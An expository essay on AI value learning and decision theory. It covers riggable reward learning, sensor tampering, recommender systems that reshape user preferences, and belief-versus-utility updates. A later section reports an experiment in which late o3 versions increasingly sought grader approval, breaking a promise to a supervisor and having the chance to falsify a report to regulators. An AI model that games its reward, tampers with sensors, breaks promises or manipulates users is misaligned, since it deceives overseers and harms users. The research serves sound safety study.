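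Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and its reward function normally rewards it for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the reward function for playing white with the one for playing black. Each is still equally likely, so the swap doesn't rig anything. But the agent will then be rewarded when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

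Armstrong and colleagues also tested the career example on a small grid. The agent could walk to either parent, to money (worth 10 to a banker) or to a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct. The ordinary agent gave each career a probability of one half until it asked someone.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own rule | Its correct score | Best correct score |
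|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Known: both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The second row is the closest to a belief pill. The agent can predict that it would learn to value medicine if it asked, so it doesn't ask. It therefore keeps its partial belief in banking, which makes the money look worthwhile.

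An agent that used a *counterfactual* rule got the best correct score in every row. Whatever it actually did, its reward function was the one it would have learned by going straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent told to maximize whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour's time. That agent can write its own reward function and put it in the envelope, but it would gain nothing by doing so if it were told to maximize what *would* have been there if nobody had switched the agent on.

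These conditions have limits. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same behavior. The counterpart of the chess process would therefore also lead the agent to lose on purpose, so designers have to check both that the agent can't influence the facts it learns about and that they are the right facts. Designers also have to define terms like "asking" and "parent" in advance. And a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, which is a serious drawback because the main attraction of an uncertain agent was that people could correct it.

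### Treating reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter tried to avoid rigging by restricting which actions the agent may take. In their main proposal, *value reinforcement learning*, the agent treats the rewards it receives as evidence about an unknown true utility function. Treating rewards as evidence doesn't prevent tampering by itself. In another chess example, an agent has a credence of 2/3 that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 that losing is worth 1. It can also reach a neutral position that is worth 0 either way, and it can fix its reward sensor at 1. If it loses and the sensor reads 1, it concludes that losing must be good and gives that outcome a score of 1. It therefore tampers with the sensor and loses on purpose.

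Everitt and Hutter's solution allows an action only if, in every state that might result, the reward the agent expects its sensor to show matches the reward it would expect from its credences about the true utility function. After losing with a fixed sensor, the agent would be certain to see a reward of 1, but its credences give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the rule forbids the action. Losing honestly is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

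Every permitted action provably has the value it would have under the agent's present credences about utility, so the agent has no incentive to tamper. It can still learn from the reward it actually sees. The designers don't have to list the ways of tampering or find where the agent's model represents the sensors.

In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state in which its sensor falsely reported the maximum reward. The rule usually allowed the restricted agent to choose only states with an accurate sensor.

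The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also requires the agent's two sets of predictions to agree whenever the sensor is working. The designers would have to arrange this using situations they know to be free of tampering. Everitt and Hutter left open how to extend the result to a series of actions and how closely the predictions have to match.

### When the agent changes what people want

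All these proposals assume a fixed fact for the agent to learn, such as which drink the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens if the agent can change that fact.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob initially rates seeing one at −100, but the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at 100. Suppose the system has ten chances to show him something, and he initially rates being left alone at 0. A system that adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step can get −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 by converting him. It doesn't need to misread any evidence, because Bob really does come to want the theories. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximize long-term engagement pursue roughly this objective.

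Using Bob's initial preferences instead would protect him in this case. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him the theories and prevent him from changing his mind. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences at the start might keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

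Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a system could have when preferences change. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. They also point out that the mathematics can't always determine which influence is undesirable. If Bob had hated exercise and the system had made him love it, the numbers could be exactly the same, but many people would approve of the change.

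A counterfactual rule doesn't solve the problem either. The system could aim at what Bob would have wanted if it had never existed. It would then have no reason to convert him, but it would also get no credit for giving him a new love of exercise, even if he was grateful for it. Rosa also had to decide which changes should count when she weighed her present preferences against those she would have as a parent. Bob's case is harder because someone else's machine is causing the change.

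### Reflection on values that are still vague

People can also be unsure of their values because they haven't yet thought them through. In the 1970s, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot modeled uncertainty about one's own values as uncertainty about an unknown number. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) instead uses Jeffrey and Bolker's theory to model someone who divides a vague option into more specific ones.

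In one example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. Both can have what they want, because the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. But sharing the orange looks like a pure conflict until they think about what each wants it for.

Suppose someone assigns a utility of 6 to "a holiday by the sea". They expect that after reflection they would assign 8 to either a quiet beach or a busy resort and 4 to the other, but they can't yet tell which would get the 8. If they book "the sea" without reflecting and are equally likely to end up at either, their expected utility is 6. If they reflect first, they can choose the better one and get 8. London and Mohseni prove that this kind of reflection always has positive expected value if it takes no time or effort and the person thinks the more specific options might differ in value. If each round of reflection does take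 time or effort and the gains keep shrinking, the person should stop when the next gain would be worth less than the time or effort needed to get it.

This extends Good's theorem from facts to values, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the person's present valuation of an option equals the average of the valuations they might reach on reflection. This assumption is close to Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, and an agent that can steer its reflection toward easily satisfied values may violate it. London and Mohseni also restrict their result to making existing commitments more precise, so it doesn't cover Bob's conversion or the effects of becoming a parent.

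Research up to 2026 therefore gives good reasons for an agent to learn about its values when it can't bias what it learns. Designers still lack a general way to prevent such bias when an agent learns from people it can influence.

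## Whether a change of utility can be told apart from a change of belief

A choice depends on both beliefs and utilities, so one choice rarely shows which of them has changed. Carroll and colleagues stipulate that Bob's preferences changed, but someone who saw only that he had started clicking on conspiracy theories could not be sure of this. Bob might want the same things as before and now believe that the theories are true. Similarly, the woman who turned down invitations after the letter might have lost her taste for company, or she might have expected to be bad company.

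### Two responses to the same evidence

Suppose the agent in the medical example sees a test result that had a probability of 0.2 if the friend has strain 1 and 0.8 if the friend has strain 2. If it conditionalizes, its credence in strain 2 rises from 0.4 to 0.32 / (0.12 + 0.32), or about 0.73. The expected utility of treatment A falls to 0.39 and that of B rises to 0.66, so the agent switches from A to B.

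Now consider a different agent that keeps its credences at 0.6 and 0.4. It responds to the result by multiplying the utility of everything that happens if the friend has strain 1 by 0.2, and the utility of everything that happens if the friend has strain 2 by 0.8. Its expected utilities are

A: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.172

B: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.292

This agent also switches to B. Both of its numbers are 0.44 times those of the agent that conditionalized, and 0.44 is the probability that the test would give this result. Multiplying every expected utility by the same positive number changes no preference, so the two agents will agree about any other treatment as well. This holds for any evidence E, because P(S) × P(E | S) equals P(E) × P(S | E):

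Σ_S P(S) × [P(E | S) × U(a, S)] = P(E) × Σ_S P(S | E) × U(a, S)

The square brackets contain the new utilities. The agent can multiply them again when more evidence arrives, and never has to touch its credences.

Vassend (2021), in *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?*, raises a puzzle based on this. The usual practice is to update the probabilities and leave the utilities alone, but the formal theory also allows the reverse. Vassend argues that nothing outside the theory justifies the usual practice either.

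The equation is correct, but the second agent now gives a recovery from strain 2 four times the utility of a recovery from strain 1, although the test result gives no reason to think that one recovery is better than the other. The two agents' preferences differ on some choices, so this oddity can't be dismissed by saying that utilities are only numbers that represent preferences.

### Events the agent can influence

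Armstrong found a practical use for the equivalence in a 2015 post, *Utility vs Probability*. Designers might want an AI to act as if some event X were more likely than it is. They could give it a false belief, but this might be dangerous, and the belief might not last. Armstrong's alternative is to change the AI's utilities. The AI's expected gain from choosing A over B is

P(X) × [u(A | X) − u(B | X)] + P(not X) × [u(A | not X) − u(B | not X)]

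Doubling the odds of X and doubling every utility in the cases where X is true both double the first term relative to the second. If X is "the friend has strain 2", the gain from choosing A over B is originally −0.24 + 0.36 = 0.12, so the agent chooses A. After either change, the two terms are in the ratio −0.48 to 0.36, so the gain is negative and the agent chooses B.

Armstrong's derivation requires that the AI can't affect X. Suppose the agent could decide which strain its friend catches. With the best treatment, strain 1 gives a 0.9 chance of recovery and strain 2 gives 0.8. An agent that has only updated its credences would choose strain 1. The agent that multiplied its utilities by 0.2 for strain 1 and 0.8 for strain 2 would compare 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 with 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and choose strain 2, which is harder to cure.

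The result also depends on the zero point, which normally doesn't affect choices. If recovery had started at 0 and non-recovery at −1, the multiplied values would be −0.02 for strain 1 and −0.16 for strain 2, and the agent would choose strain 1 instead, though its choice between treatments would stay the same. Armstrong again proposes a constant, this time to make the AI indifferent to whether X happens, but the designers then need to know the AI's own probabilities. The indifference also may not last. If X is a coin landing heads and someone the AI dislikes bets on heads, the AI will start to care how the coin lands.

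So an observer could tell the two agents apart by letting them influence which strain the friend catches. That usually isn't possible, because the friend has already caught one strain or the other.

### What a series of choices can reveal

A comment published with *Utility vs Probability* works out how much an observer could learn from watching an agent choose between two actions after many tests. For each possible state of the world, the observer needs only one number, which is the agent's prior credence in that state multiplied by the advantage of one action over the other there. In the medical example, the numbers for A over B are 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for strain 1 and 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.24 for strain 2. After a test result, the agent multiplies each number by the probability of that result under that strain, adds the products, and chooses A if the sum is positive.

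An observer can therefore learn the ratio of 0.36 to 0.24 by watching the agent, but not where the ratio comes from. An agent that started with a credence of 0.5 in each strain, and valued recovery 50% more for strain 1 than for strain 2, would have the same ratio and make the same choice after every test.

The comment then asks when a change in one component can imitate a change in the other. A change of utility can imitate a change of belief on two conditions. The agent's unchanged credences must not rule out any state that the new beliefs would allow, and it must be possible to adjust the advantage of each action separately in each state. The second condition fails if the only outcomes are "recovers" and "does not recover". With its old credences, an agent that prefers recovery will choose A however it scales those two numbers, so it can't imitate the agent that switched to B. It needs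 separate outcomes for recovery from each strain. (The comment expects the condition to hold in most practical cases because there are more possible worlds than outcomes, but this seems backwards. The more states have to share a few outcomes, the harder it is to adjust them separately.)

A change of belief can't always produce the same choices as a change of utility. If the new utilities reverse which action is best in some state, no new credences will have the same effect unless they rule that state out. Three agents all choose B after the imperfect test, but this difference affects what they choose when the laboratory then identifies the strain for certain.

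| What changed | After the imperfect test | If the laboratory finds strain 1 | If the laboratory finds strain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its credence in strain 2 rose to 0.73 | B | A | B |
| It came to value recovery from strain 2 four times as much as recovery from strain 1 | B | A | B |
| It came to want its friend not to recover | B | B | A |

The third agent kept its old credences, under which B is the treatment less likely to work. When it gets conclusive evidence of either strain, it picks the worse treatment for that strain, so an observer can identify it. The same evidence doesn't let the observer tell the other two agents apart. It is easier to discover that an agent's goal has reversed than that the agent has started to care more about some cases than others.

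### When the value of money depends on the facts

Offering the agents bets on the strain would not tell them apart. An agent with a credence of 0.73 in strain 2 should pay up to $0.73 for a ticket worth $1 if the friend has strain 2, as long as the sums are small and a dollar is worth the same to it whichever strain the friend has. But the agent with multiplied utilities values everything, including money, more if the friend has strain 2, so it will pay the same price with a credence of 0.4.

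Ordinary people can have utilities like this without following any unusual rule. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) describes a woman whose husband is paralyzed by a neurological disease. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year, and money would be worth more to her if he recovered because they could spend it together. If it would be worth three times as much, she will bet on his recovery as if she thought its chance were (3 × 0.1) / (3 × 0.1 + 0.9), or 25%.

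The example goes back to letters between the economist Robert Aumann and Savage, whose theory assumes that the value of a prize does not depend on the state. Savage replied that the problem was serious, "but I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". Some theorists have denied that the problem matters, because a theory with the wrong credences, and utilities that compensate for them, still predicts the woman's bets correctly. Tsakas answers that people often want to know someone's beliefs for reasons other than predicting their bets. For example, an investor who asks an expert about house prices wants to know what the expert believes, whether or not the expert is about to buy a house.

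Tsakas proposes asking the woman about a proxy, something she has no stake in once she knows whether her husband has recovered. Suppose he is in a drug trial, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. She thinks he has a 30% chance of recovering with the drug and 10% without it. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she won't care which he received, so her bets on that question aren't distorted. They imply a probability of 0.25 for the placebo if he recovers and about 0.56 if he doesn't. These must average to the 0.5 she was told, which is possible only if her overall credence in his recovery is 0.2. Her credence in his recovery with the placebo, which the experimenter wanted to know, is then 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.1.

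The same method can separate the two agents in the medical example. Suppose a doctor has diagnosed strain 2, and the agent learns that, given this diagnosis, the doctor is equally likely to be an infallible expert or a charlatan who guesses. An experimenter offers bets on whether the doctor is a charlatan, and the bets count only if the friend turns out to have strain 2. Under that condition, the agent that changed its credences will give a probability of 0.73 / 1.73, or 0.42, that the doctor is a charlatan, while the agent that changed its utilities will give 0.4 / 1.4, or 0.29.

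This is progress, but the experimenter now has to assume instead that the agent doesn't care about the proxy itself. That would be false if the drug had nasty side effects. It would also be false of an agent that consistently followed Vassend's alternative, because that agent would change its utilities again when it learned about the doctor. For example, it might value money more if the doctor was an expert.

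*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) assumes the standard view that information does not change tastes. An experimenter could test this assumption by using a proxy both before and after giving someone information.

If the value of prizes doesn't depend on the state, many choices together can distinguish a change of utility from a change of belief, though a single choice can't. A theorem in *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) shows that how often an agent picks each option from every possible pair determines both its utilities and how its credences are distributed after it receives information. Suppose an observer can't see whether the friend has a rash but knows that the agent can. The agent's credence in strain 2 will be 0.67 with a rash and 0.09 without one. Offered either a prize if the friend has strain 2 or a 50% chance of the same prize, it will take the first option 54% of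 the time. Varying that 50% chance reveals the two credences.

Real data cover far fewer than every possible pair. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) tests a statistical model designed for studying language models' decisions. When the researchers tried to recover known beliefs and utilities from choices under uncertainty, their estimates of both were imprecise, and errors in one tended to offset errors in the other. They could still estimate fairly precisely how sensitive the choices were to expected utility. Adding choices between gambles with stated probabilities should help, because if the agent accepts those probabilities, its utilities can be estimated without also having to estimate its beliefs.

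### Practical reasons to update beliefs

Even if Vassend is right that nothing in decision theory forbids updating utilities, there are practical reasons not to. The forum post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* and the discussion below it suggest that keeping utilities fixed saves work. Preferences that fit a probability function and a utility function also fit a pair of probability functions, much as Jeffrey and Bolker's theory allows some exchange of probability for desirability. But an agent that used two probability functions would have to update both.

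The other reason is that beliefs are easier to share. If two people start with similar credences and one of them learns a lot about strain 2, that person can report a credence of 0.73. The other can use that number even for a quite different goal, such as ordering the right amount of each drug for a hospital. An agent that had responded to the evidence by changing its utilities instead of its credences would still report 0.4. To pass on what it had learned, it would have to list the evidence or explain how it had rescaled all its utilities.

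That rescaling has to cover every decision the strain could affect. If the agent multiplied only the utility of its friend's recovery, it would choose the right treatment but still stock its own medicine cabinet as if strain 1 were more likely. Observers can use this to roughly judge ordinary cases. A new belief should change behavior wherever the fact matters, while someone who has come to care more about one kind of patient will probably act differently only toward those patients. This test can fail because people often don't apply what they know, but it is better than looking at a single choice.

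Updating utilities is sometimes easier than updating probabilities. In *"Bayes' Theorem" for Utility*, Tesfatsion (1976) considers a shopkeeper who repeatedly orders perishable stock and can easily calculate profits but finds it hard to estimate how likely each level of demand is. Tesfatsion's rule starts with a score for each order size and adds the profit that size would have made in each period. Suppose the shopkeeper initially expects to make $50 by ordering 10 units and $60 by ordering 20. Customers then want only 10, so the smaller order would have made $50 and the larger one nothing. The scores become 100 and 60, and the shopkeeper orders 10 next time without revising any probabilities. This rule differs from the one that multiplies utilities by the probability of the evidence, and it is meant for repeated decisions in which the choice doesn't affect what happens. It shows that people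 can learn from experience without explicitly updating their beliefs.

### Changing beliefs to find out what a model is after

An experimenter can also change an agent's beliefs in a known way and see whether its behavior changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models. Developers often train these models with an automated grader that scores their answers. A model whose goal is to do what its users or developers intend will usually give the same answers as one whose goal is a high score. The two should answer differently if they come to believe that the grader rewards something the users or developers don't want.

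The researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and transcripts of meetings. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing Python code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse this. Both styles work equally well, so the measure of interest is the gap between the copies:

gap = (how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (how often it uses that style when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

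The documents describe only what people and graders prefer. They never show an AI system using either style, because if they had, the model might have just copied it.

Two copies are necessary because beliefs affect one another. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues taught a model that a fictional European law required a certain style. The model had no interest in pleasing the European Union, but its behavior changed anyway, because they had previously trained it to please OpenAI's leadership and it reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law. Setting two parties against each other prevents this inference.

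The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The researchers tested every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional law, using three features of coding style in both directions, which required 36 trained copies of each version. Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the earliest and latest versions in every pairing that included the grader, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth in the grader's favor was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others.

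Another experiment examined honesty instead of coding style. The model could finish a task only by using a tool that it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

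According to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite in each case. So the late version broke its promise mainly when it had learned that the grader would approve and the leadership would not. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose aims they already knew. For a model they had trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users on short coding problems was 81 percentage points in the grader's favor. Models trained to please users or the leadership showed large gaps in favor of those parties on the same problems, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three other sets of tasks. A model that another organization had trained in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tests had an average gap of 86 points, compared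 with 33 for the original model.

### Did the documents change only beliefs?

The method works as intended only if the documents do not change the model's aims. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and did not compare the models before and after on a wide range of unrelated prompts. Some of their results suggest the assumption is not quite true.

Models trained to please a particular party followed that party's wishes in 67% to 72% of test cases about unrelated matters before they were trained on the documents, and in 37% to 46% afterwards. Training on the documents therefore affected more than their beliefs about coding style. It may have damaged their performance in general, since part of the drop seems to come from cases in which they followed no party, and they still favored their own party about three times as often as either of the others.

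In the honesty experiment, both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break its promise less often than before. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in the model's reasoning. The experiment doesn't show whether this was a change in what the model attends to or in what it values.

Comparing the copies removes much of this problem, because if both sets of documents make a model more honest by the same amount, the difference between the copies stays the same. The documents about the grader could still be more persuasive than those about users, but the researchers used the same documents at every stage of training, so this alone wouldn't explain why the gap grew. They also checked whether late versions just reasoned for longer or remembered the documents better. The gap still grew when they counted only answers in which the model had correctly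 recalled a preference from the documents, although very few of the early version's answers met that condition.

The models' answers about what they believed were not a reliable guide to their beliefs. The model trained to please OpenAI's leadership gave the right answer about what the fictional law required only 27% of the time. It could learn the fact, since it answered correctly every time after training on the documents about the law alone. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both what the law required and what the leadership preferred, considered what the leadership would want, and gave the leadership's preference. As with the fox and the grapes, the model's aims affected what it reported as fact.

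A larger gap also doesn't necessarily mean that o3 came to care more about the grader. Suppose the model breaks its promise when its credence that it is being graded, multiplied by the value it places on the grader's approval, exceeds the value it places on honesty. With a credence of 0.3 and a value of 10, the product is 3, and doubling either number raises it to 6. Late versions of o3 mentioned the grader more often in their reasoning, which would fit an increase in either the credence or the value. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary how confident the model is that it is being graded, as well as what it thinks the grader wants.

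The experiment also does not show whether approval is a basic preference. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid further changes to its goals, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Their results are good evidence that o3's honesty came to depend heavily on its beliefs about the grader, but weaker evidence about what, if anything, the model ultimately wanted.

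### Calling every change a belief shift

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether long conversations and reading change what models say and do. They asked a model a question, had it debate, read or do research, and then asked the question again. They also gave it tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side. They counted any change in its answer or choice of tool as a belief shift.

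GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading material from the opposing side. The models' actions also changed, but not always by the same amount. After debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated answers in 24.9% of cases and its actions in 40%.

These figures show that the models' positions are unstable, but not that their beliefs changed. A model that switches sides on gun control may have accepted a new claim about how many lives a law would save, given more weight to liberty, or just gone along with the last speaker. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers and actions may not match its internal beliefs, and they leave that question for later work.

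GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases when the other model tried to persuade it with information and in 60.8% when the other model appealed to values. These rates are grouped by the type of argument, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-5's beliefs or its values changed. Someone may notice a fact because of an appeal to fairness, or come to care more about fairness after hearing a vivid fact. Asking the model to estimate the relevant facts before and after each conversation would begin to separate the two kinds of change. If its estimates stayed the same while its position reversed, a change of belief about those facts would be a poor explanation.
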